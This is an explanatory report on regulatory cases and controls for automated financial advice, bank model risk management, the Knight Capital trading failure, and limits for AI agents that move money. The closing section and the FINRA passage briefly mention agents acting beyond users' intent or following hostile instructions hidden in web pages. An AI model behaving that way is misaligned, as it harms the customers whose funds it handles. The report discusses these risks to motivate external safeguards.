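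Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their Wealthfront accounts to avoid any transaction that might trigger a wash sale. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), this was false from October 2012 until mid-May 2016, and the software had not been programmed to do it. Wash sales could happen when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when a client ordered a trade, and they occurred in at least 31% of the accounts enrolled in the tax-loss harvesting strategy. But they represented only about 2.3% of the tax losses that Wealthfront harvested between 2014 and 2016. The company paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered unrelated problems with its marketing, and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

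The SEC does not identify who noticed the problem. Comparing a design document with the promise on the website would probably have exposed it, as would a single test case in which the software sells a fund at a loss and the client orders the same fund ten days later. The SEC faulted Wealthfront for having no written procedure to confirm that what it told clients about wash sales matched what it did.

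Betterment's problems better illustrate change control. In January 2016 it had too much trading to handle, so it began scanning each client's account for losses every other trading day instead of daily. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) records that Betterment did not analyse how this might affect clients and did not tell them. Some of its materials still promised daily scanning more than three years later. During that time it told clients by email after a harvesting trade that the service worked for them "every day".

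Two coding errors also switched off harvesting for accounts whose owners had switched it on. The first affected more than 600 joint trust accounts between November 2015 and June 2018. The second, caused by two databases that did not connect properly, affected at least 150 accounts from April 2016 to January 2019. Betterment learned of the first error when a client asked about it, and of the second when an outside investment adviser did. A weekly list of accounts that had harvesting switched on but had not been scanned would have revealed both.

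| Problem at Betterment | Accounts or clients that lost out | Lost tax benefits | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning every other day | About 25,000 | About $1.9 million | About $76 |
| Undisclosed limits for clients with several portfolios | At least 3,200 | About $1 million | About $310 |
| Two coding errors | At least 700 | About $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

The averages, calculated from the SEC's totals, help explain why so few people complained and why complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring. A client is unlikely to notice the loss of $76 in tax savings over three years, particularly if she does not know she should have had them. The coding errors cost each affected client far more, but they affected so few people that they hardly showed in the firm's overall results.

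Betterment's first attempts to put things right were also incomplete. It wrongly concluded that the error in the trust accounts had harmed nobody, so it told no other affected clients. It told clients affected by the other error that they might have missed opportunities in 2018, though it knew the problem had lasted almost three years. Its credits of about $28,600 covered only 2018. For part of the period it had not kept accurate records of who had switched the service on, and a firm without such records will struggle to find everyone it should compensate.

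In 2017 Betterment adopted a policy that required its compliance chief to check whether software changes called for new disclosures, but the inaccurate statements continued for almost two more years. Such a check depends on the reviewer knowing what changed, and the SEC found that until 2021 the company lacked adequate procedures to ensure that its engineers and compliance staff communicated.

Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay a $9 million penalty and, as the SEC (2023) announced, to distribute money to affected clients. The expected median payout to clients who may have missed tax benefits was less than $100, according to a statement quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023).

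### Software that did what the firm wanted

Testing would not have caught the problem with Charles Schwab's robo-adviser, because the code worked. Schwab launched the service in March 2015. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022) explains that Schwab charged no advisory fee for it but required clients to hold pre-set amounts of cash. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022) puts the amounts at 6% to 29.4% of a portfolio. Schwab deposited the cash with its own bank, which lent it out, according to JD Supra. The bank kept the difference between what it earned on the loans and what it paid clients.

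A client with $20,000 and a 10% cash allocation would have $2,000 in the bank. If cash paid 0.5% and the rest of her portfolio earned 6%, holding the cash would cost her $110 a year. Her statements would not show this as a charge, and she might even be content, because cash holds its value when markets fall.

Schwab told its robo-adviser clients that a disciplined method designed to seek the best returns determined how much cash their portfolios held. The firm's own analyses had already shown that this allocation would make clients less money under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients About Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). The misleading statements continued until November 2018. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to settle.

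The duty to manage conflicts of interest fits this case best. Australian firms giving personal advice must put the client's interests before their own. A design document could have helped if it had to explain each allocation, because someone would have had to write down that the cash allocation paid for the service. South Africa's requirement to understand the "preferences or biases" in an algorithm is also relevant, provided firms read it to include a preference for their own profit. But a document only helps if whoever reads it is willing to object, which at Schwab would have meant objecting to the source of the product's income.

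Robinhood used software to decide which customers could trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price and can quickly lose all their value. The customers chose their own trades, so this was not advice in the ordinary sense. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) requires a broker to investigate a customer's finances and aims before approving an options account, and a principal (a qualified supervisor) must approve it. In its June 2021 settlement with Robinhood, FINRA found that the firm had relied on programs it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by principals.

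The programs often approved people based on inconsistent or illogical information. As a result, thousands of customers could trade options even though they did not meet Robinhood's own criteria or their accounts contained warning signs. The failure began in December 2017, when Robinhood started offering options, and continued for more than three years before the settlement. A simple case for the test plan would be a 19-year-old who claims three years of experience with options. He should not pass, because he would have been 16 when he started. A principal who read a random sample of approvals each week would also have had a good chance of finding such accounts.

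FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, plus interest. Those sums also covered system failures and false information Robinhood gave customers, including about how much cash they had, so they do not show how much was for the approvals alone. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges, as is usual in such settlements.

### Why the charge was usually a false statement

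In the Wealthfront, Betterment and Schwab cases, the SEC's main complaint was that the firm had misled its clients. It did not claim that a competent adviser would have recommended different portfolios. Misleading clients is relatively easy to prove, because the section of the Advisers Act that the SEC used against Wealthfront and Betterment requires only negligence, not intent to deceive. The evidence is also clear. For example, Wealthfront's code did not do what the company had promised on its website, and an investigator could compare the two.

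Poor advice has no such reference point. A robo-adviser might recommend 60% in shares to a 40-year-old when one good human adviser would say 50% and another 75%. A loss is weak evidence of poor advice, since sound portfolios also lose money in bad years. To show that the software was at fault, a regulator needs to know what it should have recommended, and experts will disagree about that within wide limits.

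Some of the conduct in these cases may have been reasonable. If a client orders a purchase that causes a wash sale, the software is arguably working properly when it carries out the order. Betterment limited harvesting for clients with several portfolios to protect them from wash sales, which was sensible. Scanning every other day might have been a fair compromise when the system was overloaded. In each case the firm could have avoided much of the trouble by describing the service accurately. Only the coding errors were plainly defects in the product. The SEC could estimate their cost because harvesting follows fixed rules, so an investigator can work out what the software would have done without the error.

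This record gives little idea of how much automated advice is poor, because bad advice from a firm that made no specific promise would probably not have appeared in it. Firms can also respond to such cases by promising less. In July 2018 Betterment added a clause to its contract saying that it did not guarantee how often it would harvest losses. The SEC objected that Betterment had not notified existing clients. If it had, the clause might have protected the firm without improving the service.

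Clients cannot depend on lawsuits as an alternative. ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported that six days before the Schwab settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action alleging that the firm had breached its duty to clients through the same product.

Robinhood's case suggests a better approach. FINRA had a rule about how a firm must approve accounts and could show that Robinhood had not followed it, so it did not have to show that any particular customer should have stayed away from options. The SEC used a weaker version of the same idea when it charged Wealthfront and Betterment with lacking adequate written procedures. The detailed steps in the Australian and South African texts make such cases easier to bring, because an examiner can quickly establish that a test plan is missing. The danger is that firms will produce excellent test plans for mediocre software. Even so, a firm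 that has to record its software's defects will find it harder to claim later that it did not know about them.

Examinations can also find problems that never become cases. In November 2021 the SEC's examiners published a risk alert, *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), after looking at how firms formulated and marketed their advice. Nearly all of the advisers they examined received a deficiency letter, according to Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert for Advisers*. Such a letter lists problems for the firm to correct and is not a finding that clients lost money, but the number of firms that received one suggests that the four cases were not isolated.

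### The same duties for generative AI

American regulators have so far mostly applied their existing rules to generative AI. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA reminded brokers that its rules are technology-neutral and cover generative AI whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, suggested that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, track which version of a model they used and when, and have people review outputs. It also warned that AI agents might act beyond what the user intended, and that their chains of steps could be hard to trace afterwards.

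In 2023 the SEC proposed that brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The proposal came closer than anything else in American rules to dealing directly with a case like Schwab's, because better disclosure would not have satisfied it. Firms objected that it was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

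In their priorities for the year to September 2026, SEC examiners planned to check whether firms' claims about AI were accurate, whether firms supervised its use adequately, and whether automated tools gave advice consistent with investors' profiles. The third check is encouraging because it concerns the quality of the advice. Enforcement, however, began with the familiar problem of false claims. In March 2024 two small advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle charges over what they had said about their use of AI.

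Some of the older duties are hard to apply to language models. The Australian and South African definitions of automated advice are wide enough to include a chatbot that recommends funds, but a firm cannot draw a decision tree for a language model, and it cannot store old versions of a model that runs only on the provider's computers. The nearest substitute is to save each prompt and answer with the name of the model version. Those records would not explain an answer, but the firm could use them to find and contact the customers who received a wrong one.

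## How do banks test and monitor the models they rely on?

Banks relied on software whose reasoning is hard to follow long before chatbots became common. A large bank may use hundreds of statistical models to approve loans, spot fraud and estimate losses, and it controls them through a process called model risk management. The main American text on this process is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which bankers call SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it in April 2026 with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, guidance from 2011 that prompted similar texts around the world, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy CRA.

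Suppose a bank with $200 billion in assets wants to use a model to score applicants for personal loans. The bank and its figures are invented, but the testing and monitoring steps follow SR 26-2.

### From purpose to approval

Developers start by stating the model's purpose, such as estimating the chance that an applicant for an unsecured loan of up to $25,000 will fall 90 days behind within a year. They use this statement to decide which past loans to study and which outcome to predict. The statement also protects the bank if the small-business team later starts scoring shopkeepers with the model, because anyone who reads it can see that nobody has tested the model for that use. The agencies warn that even an accurate model can carry high risk when people misuse it.

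The developers have records of 120,000 loans. They set aside a random fifth of the loans made between 2020 and 2023 and build the model on the rest. An out-of-sample test on that fifth shows whether the model has learned general patterns or only memorised the loans it was built on. They also keep back every loan made in 2024 for an out-of-time test. This test is usually harder to pass and closer to real use, because next year's applicants will also differ from those in the data. For example, government payments during the pandemic helped many borrowers keep up with their debts. A model built on loans from those years might do well on the held-out fifth but badly on the 2024 loans.

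Both tests should check whether the model ranks applicants by risk correctly and whether its predicted default rate matches the actual rate. A model can give worse scores to the people who default more often and still predict that 4% will default when 6% do.

Validation comes next, generally before first use. It includes assessing conceptual soundness, which SR 26-2 defines as examining and documenting the model's design, its construction and the developers' own tests. Design includes the assumptions, the choice of data and any judgement calls. A validator might ask why the model gives worse scores to people who moved house recently, and whether that pattern will last. For models with no theory to examine, the agencies suggest measuring which inputs most affect the score, or comparing the model with another. If a model with five inputs predicts defaults almost as well as one with 400, the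 bank may prefer the smaller one because its staff can understand it.

Outcomes analysis, the other main part, compares the model's outputs with what happened and judges the results against the model's purpose. The tests on held-out loans are an early form of it, and the bank repeats the comparison once its new loans have had time to go bad.

SR 26-2 also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis that continues for as long as the bank uses the model. The people who do it need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. If the validator finds that the model underestimates defaults among self-employed applicants, and the head of lending launches it without answering the finding, the challenge has not been effective. The Federal Reserve had already said in its 2011 letter that effective challenge depended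 on "incentives, competence, and influence".

The agencies do not prescribe who approves a model. Many banks use a committee, which may attach conditions, such as a lower loan limit for self-employed applicants until the developers fix the model. If an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete, the agencies recommend that the bank tell users about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. CRA adds that such cases should be rare and that the bank should set a deadline for completing validation.

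The bank then adds the model to its inventory. A useful entry gives the model's purpose, owner, version, known weaknesses and last validation, and lists the other models that depend on it. The bank can see, for instance, that three models use the same credit bureau's data, so an error in that data would affect all three. The inventory also helps the bank decide how much work each model deserves. In SR 26-2, this depends on materiality, which combines the model's purpose with its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. For an immaterial model, the bank may need to do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it material.

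### Checking for drift

The bank told its staff to expect 50% of applicants in the high-score band, where risk is lowest, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the low band. Six months after launch, the actual shares were 35%, 35% and 30%. Many lenders measure this kind of change with the population stability index. For each band, they subtract the expected share from the actual share, multiply the result by the natural logarithm of actual divided by expected, and add up the products.

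| Score band | Expected | Actual | Actual minus expected | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |

The total is about 0.10. A fall in one band cannot cancel a rise in another, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so their product is never negative.

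Under a common industry rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 means little change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one suggests a serious shift. This bank's index is at the 0.10 boundary. SR 26-2 contains no drift index or numerical limit, and leaves each bank to set its own performance thresholds. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the number of applications. A shift at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight with 40 applications, but almost never with 4,000.

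The index shows that the mix of scores has changed, but not why. A rival may have tightened its lending, so that customers it rejects now apply to this bank, or a software update may have started recording missing incomes as zero. Staff can calculate the same index for each input to find which ones have changed. The index also does not show whether applicants have become riskier or safer. If the high and low labels in the table were swapped, applicants would have become safer, but the total would still be 0.10.

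The index also cannot show whether the model is still accurate. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 1%, 4% and 10% for the three bands. If every prediction remained correct, the change in mix would raise the average default rate across applicants from 3.7% to 4.75%. The applicants would be riskier, but the model would still be accurate. If instead the mix stayed the same but defaults in the high band rose from 1% to 3%, the index would be zero even though the model would badly underestimate defaults for half of the applicants.

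Outcomes analysis would catch that error, but only after the loans had aged, which takes a year under this model's definition of default. The index gives a crude warning earlier. Even a weekly check would be far too slow for trading software, which can do damage in minutes. Outcomes analysis also misses good borrowers whom the model wrongly rejects, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To find these errors, some lenders buy data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, or approve a small random sample of people just below the cut-off.

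The bank's response depends on the type of error. If defaults are 50% higher than predicted in every band, developers can recalibrate the model by adjusting its estimates upwards. Until they finish, the bank might use an overlay, which is a manual adjustment to the model's output. If middle-band borrowers start defaulting more often than low-band borrowers, recalibrating won't help, because the model ranks borrowers in the wrong order. The bank has to rebuild the model or withdraw it.

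### A vendor's model

Many banks would buy this model from a vendor that keeps the code, data and method secret. The agencies say the same principles apply, and that the bank's own staff or outsiders can validate the model. They recommend that the bank understand the model's design, development data and performance, monitor the model, and document any changes made to suit the bank.

A validator can test a vendor's credit-scoring model without seeing its code. She would start with the vendor's documents, which should state what the score predicts, which borrowers and years the data covered, and where the model performs poorly. A score built to predict missed credit card payments may not predict missed car loan payments well. She can then do an ordinary outcomes analysis by asking the vendor to score 20,000 of the bank's past borrowers, using only what the bank knew when they applied, and comparing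 the scores with whether they repaid.

A bank testing a vendor's model on its own loans should choose loans made after the vendor finished building the model. If the vendor bought its data from a credit bureau, that data may have included the bank's older loans, and testing on them would make the model look better than it is.

The validator can also test the model on invented applicants who differ in only one respect. If a 10% rise in income makes an otherwise identical applicant look riskier, the vendor should explain why. CRA suggests that larger banks build their own benchmark models. The validator could then find the applicants on whom the two models disagree most and read their files first. None of these methods shows how the vendor's model would handle applicants unlike the bank's past borrowers, so a bank entering a new market should start with small loans.

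CRA considers the expectations on vendor models hard for small banks to meet, since they have little power over a major supplier, and it favours pooled validation. Its briefing goes too far in saying that banks "must" understand a vendor's model, because SR 26-2 only describes sound practice. But small banks do face a practical difficulty, and ten that buy the same score could share the cost of one good validation, although each would still have to check the score on its own borrowers.

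The contract matters too, especially for AI that the vendor operates. The law firm Mayer Brown's advice to banks, *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), recommends that they define permitted uses in the contract in terms they can test, and put any expansion of an AI agent's access or autonomy through change control.

The US banking agencies also proposed, in September 2026, to replace their general 2023 guidance on suppliers because its detailed examples had turned into "de facto checklists", according to Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The replacement would be non-binding, like the 2023 text, and the agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

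### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 keeps most of the routine from SR 11-7 but applies it to fewer banks and fewer tools. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) explained that the Fed intended the earlier guidance for every banking organisation it supervised, scaled to size and complexity. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets. It may still be relevant to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or has moved beyond traditional community banking.

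The definition of a model is also narrower. SR 11-7 covered quantitative methods that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. The new definition requires the method to be "complex", drops the word "mathematical", and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The bank's credit score is clearly still a model, but a handwritten rule to refuse anyone who went bankrupt in the past two years probably isn't, even though it could turn away more people than the score does. CRA sensibly advises banks to continue to monitor tools that fall outside the definition.

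The agencies withdrew several older documents at the same time. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, lists among them the model risk booklet in the OCC's examiners' handbook and the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

The biggest change is SR 26-2's statement that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The 2011 letter referred to "supervisory expectations". A footnote in SR 26-2 adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly.

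That exception has since become narrower. In August the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule, in force since 2 November, that defines an unsafe or unsound practice. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be likely to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. Reputational damage that doesn't affect the bank's finances does not count. The Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

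The OCC's bulletin on the rule does not mention model risk, but the consequence for models seems clear. Suppose the $200 billion bank never validated its credit score, and the model underestimates defaults by one percentage point on $1 billion of loans. The extra defaults would come to about $10 million, which is unlikely to be material for a bank of that size. An examiner who found the gap would struggle to call it unsafe or unsound. A model that discriminated unlawfully would be a different matter, because the agencies can still demand corrections for violations of banking law. (Refused borrowers also have a separate legal right to an explanation.)

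### The gap for generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 covers conventional AI, such as a machine-learning credit score, but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". For these, banks are supposed to use their existing governance to work out suitable controls. Agents often contain conventional models, so the guidance can cover only part of an agent. If an agent collects an applicant's documents, obtains her credit score and drafts the decision, the guidance covers only the scoring model.

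The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still planned in May, when Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took it as a sign that formal guidance would follow. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC separately asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology, including how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments.

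Examiners have received more help with AI than banks have. In September the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). The OCC's November framework for its own examiners also deals partly with model risk. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the federal government's new name for AI and says some established model-risk principles may be "instructive" for these systems. Banks may need to adapt how often they validate models and how independent the validator is.

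Supervisors are already questioning banks without waiting for new guidance. In October, Khaleej Times carried a Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which cited unnamed sources as saying that the Fed, OCC and FDIC were asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut the agents down.

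### Britain and Canada kept a wider net

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) adopted much of SR 11-7's approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024. The statement's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs poorly. It applies to banks that have the PRA's permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects these banks to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and to consider similar controls for important rule-based tools that are not strictly models. These banks could therefore still apply such controls to the bankruptcy rule, which probably falls outside the American definition of a model.

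Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has gone further. CRA reads OSFI's Guideline E-23 as treating almost any algorithm that turns data into an output as a model, including AI that nobody can interpret. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and covers federally regulated insurers as well as banks. An international bank could therefore list the same chatbot in its Canadian model inventory but not in its American one. CRA recommends keeping a single inventory of every use and matching it to each country's requirements. This seems sensible, since the chatbot's faults will be the same in both countries.

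### Is lighter guidance better?

A bank has only so many good validators. If they spend months documenting 300 spreadsheets, they have less time for the credit model used to decide who gets a loan. CRA found that many practitioners welcomed the chance to concentrate on models that matter. Heavy requirements can also keep bad models in use, because a bank that needs nine months to validate a replacement may keep an old score it knows is worse. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes this argument when it credits SR 26-2 with recognising "the risk of not using models". It also defends the exclusion of generative AI, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework.

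Critics complain in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out the hardest questions by themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objects more broadly to recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, and wants the regulators to scrap them, as Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. Her concern is cyber risk, but the argument also applies to models. A validator who wants to delay a profitable launch needs influence, and some of it used to come from being able to say that the examiners would object.

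The narrower focus on material models makes sense, but the promise not to criticise is harder to justify. A missing validation is obvious and fairly cheap to correct before launch, while material financial harm may not show until thousands of loans have gone bad. A test based on the bank's finances also gives little weight to creditworthy people who are wrongly refused, since the bank loses only some interest by refusing them. The National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026) notes that examiners can still record a lesser weakness as a "supervisory observation", but that the bank does not have to correct it or tell its board.

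## What controls work when a system acts faster than a person can follow?

When software acts faster than a person can follow, people have to do most of their supervising beforehand, by deciding what it may do and what will stop it automatically. On 1 August 2012, software at the American broker Knight Capital made more than 4 million unwanted trades in about 45 minutes. That is roughly 1,500 a second, too many for anyone to approve individually. By contrast, a bank may have months to notice that a credit model has gone wrong.

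### How Knight lost $460 million

The fault was in SMARS, the software that sent Knight's share orders to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller "child" orders. It might, for example, split a parent order of 1,000 shares into ten child orders of 100 shares each.

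Power Peg, an old function in SMARS, relied on a counter to stop it once it had traded enough shares to fill the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another point in SMARS without retesting Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

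In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had activated Power Peg. Technicians began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but one of them failed to copy it to one of SMARS's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

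Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the opening, Power Peg kept sending child orders for 212 parent orders, although another part of Knight's system had recorded those parent orders as filled. In about 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with a net long position (shares it had bought) of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position (shares it had sold without owning them) of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.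 In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Senior staff at Knight saw when the market opened that a large position was building in an account for trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. If the final positions had grown at a steady rate, Knight would have passed the limit in about a second. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

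Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started Power Peg on those servers too. The mistake was understandable, since the new code was the obvious change. Disconnecting SMARS did not require knowing the cause, but Knight had given the technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

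The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first case under the SEC's Market Access Rule.

### Matching the controls to the failure

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight failed. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, that have an abnormal price or size, or that look like duplicates. Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. The rule does not specifically mention a kill function or a separate test environment.

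The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, is more detailed. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment markets, and British firms must also follow a version of it. The table compares the controls in both texts with what happened at Knight.

| What happened at Knight | Control | Where it appears | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
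| Knight moved the counter without retesting Power Peg | Testing apart from the live market, repeated after substantial changes | RTS 6 | Yes, if the tests included unused code |
| A technician missed a server | Review before each material change | RTS 6 | Only if someone also checked the servers afterwards |
| Live orders reached the faulty server | Limits on stocks, orders and positions at launch | RTS 6 | Yes, if the limits covered every server |
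| SMARS kept sending orders | Automatic limits before an order leaves the firm | Both | Yes, probably within seconds |
| Staff watched a slow screen with no alerts | Alerts within five seconds | RTS 6 | Partly |
| Staff left SMARS connected | Kill function and shutdown plan | RTS 6 | Yes, once someone used them |
| Earlier reviews overlooked SMARS | Yearly review or self-assessment | Both | Only if reviewers asked how SMARS could fail |

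An automatic limit on Knight's total trading would probably have saved it the most money. A cap on the size of each order would have let nearly all of them through, because the average trade was about 100 shares. RTS 6 requires several controls that limit totals, including a maximum number of messages to the market and a "throttle", which disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

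The location of the limit also matters. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but those checks could not catch an error that SMARS itself introduced. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that had entered it.

RTS 6 also requires firms, before they deploy an algorithm, to set limits on the number of stocks and markets, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. Knight installed its code in stages, but the exchange's programme had not started, so this did not test the code on the live orders that would trigger the fault. A cap on the first day's trading could have kept the loss small. But if Knight had written the cap into the new code, it would not have worked on the eighth server, which never received that code. For this reason, a limit is more reliable when it sits outside the software it is meant to restrain.

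Alerts are too slow to be the main defence. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $12 million every five seconds. If an employee had taken two minutes to understand an alert and act on it, the positions would have grown by almost $300 million in that time.

RTS 6 requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders. This function does not reverse completed trades, and on its own it would not have stopped SMARS from sending new orders. RTS 6 therefore also requires arrangements to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

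A yearly review can miss a serious risk if nobody asks about it. Knight's first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also had a clear warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used leftover test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether others could send erroneous orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that it complied. He did not notice this drafting error.

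### How well firms comply now

Basic controls have become normal. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls. At many of them, the internal gateway blocked any order that breached a limit.

The weaknesses were mostly in testing and in how people oversaw the controls. Some firms' simulations covered too few market conditions, and firms that used another company's algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations. Some firms had not made clear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge traders. The FCA required two of the ten firms to provide attestations, which are formal commitments to fix a problem, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). These findings come largely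 from firms' self-assessments, supporting documents and meetings, so they are better evidence of how firms organise their controls than of how the controls would perform in a crisis.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found much the same in a 2024 exercise that followed a sudden crash in Nordic share prices two years earlier. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but their practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) responds partly by distinguishing "hard blocks" from "soft blocks". A soft block warns the trader, who can override it. A hard block stops the order, and the trader should not be able to override it or get round it by changing the limit or splitting the order.

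ESMA also counts software that splits up orders, as SMARS did, as algorithmic trading subject to the rules. The same applies to software whose orders a trader approves, because the algorithm has still chosen the price, quantity or timing. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A reviewer could have looked up the single change that caused Knight's fault, but with a model that adjusts itself every night, the firm would have to compare the model's current behaviour with that of the version it last tested.

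### What carries over to AI agents

AI agents that move money for customers could soon need similar controls. According to Mills, the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million transactions that agents initiated in one week of February 2026, or about 200 a second.

Suppose the robo-adviser's customer also has an agent that moves spare cash into whichever savings account pays the most. Until the end of the year, she allows it to transfer up to £500 at a time and £2,000 a month, and only to accounts in her own name. Mills calls this bounded, revocable consent. The limits work like a broker's pre-trade controls. Her bank could reject a £5,000 transfer or, after four transfers in a day, suspend the agent until she turned it back on.

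Her bank should enforce these limits itself, even if the agent's provider promises to do so. An agent that misreads her instructions, or follows hostile ones hidden in a web page, may ignore its own limits as well. The trading rules in RTS 6 already require a broker that lets clients send orders through its systems to apply its own controls to those orders, separate from any the clients use.

To enforce the limits, the bank has to know which customer an agent is acting for and what she has allowed it to do. Britain has no register of companies that operate agents, and Mills warns that a bank cannot tell a genuine agent from an impersonator. Britain also has no standard way for a customer to delegate a range of financial actions. Open banking, the system through which customers let other companies use their bank accounts, is designed for a person to click "approve". Card networks and technology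 companies are developing their own standards, but these do not work together, and the rules for withdrawing consent differ between platforms. If a customer revokes her agent's authority on one platform, it may therefore still be able to act on another.

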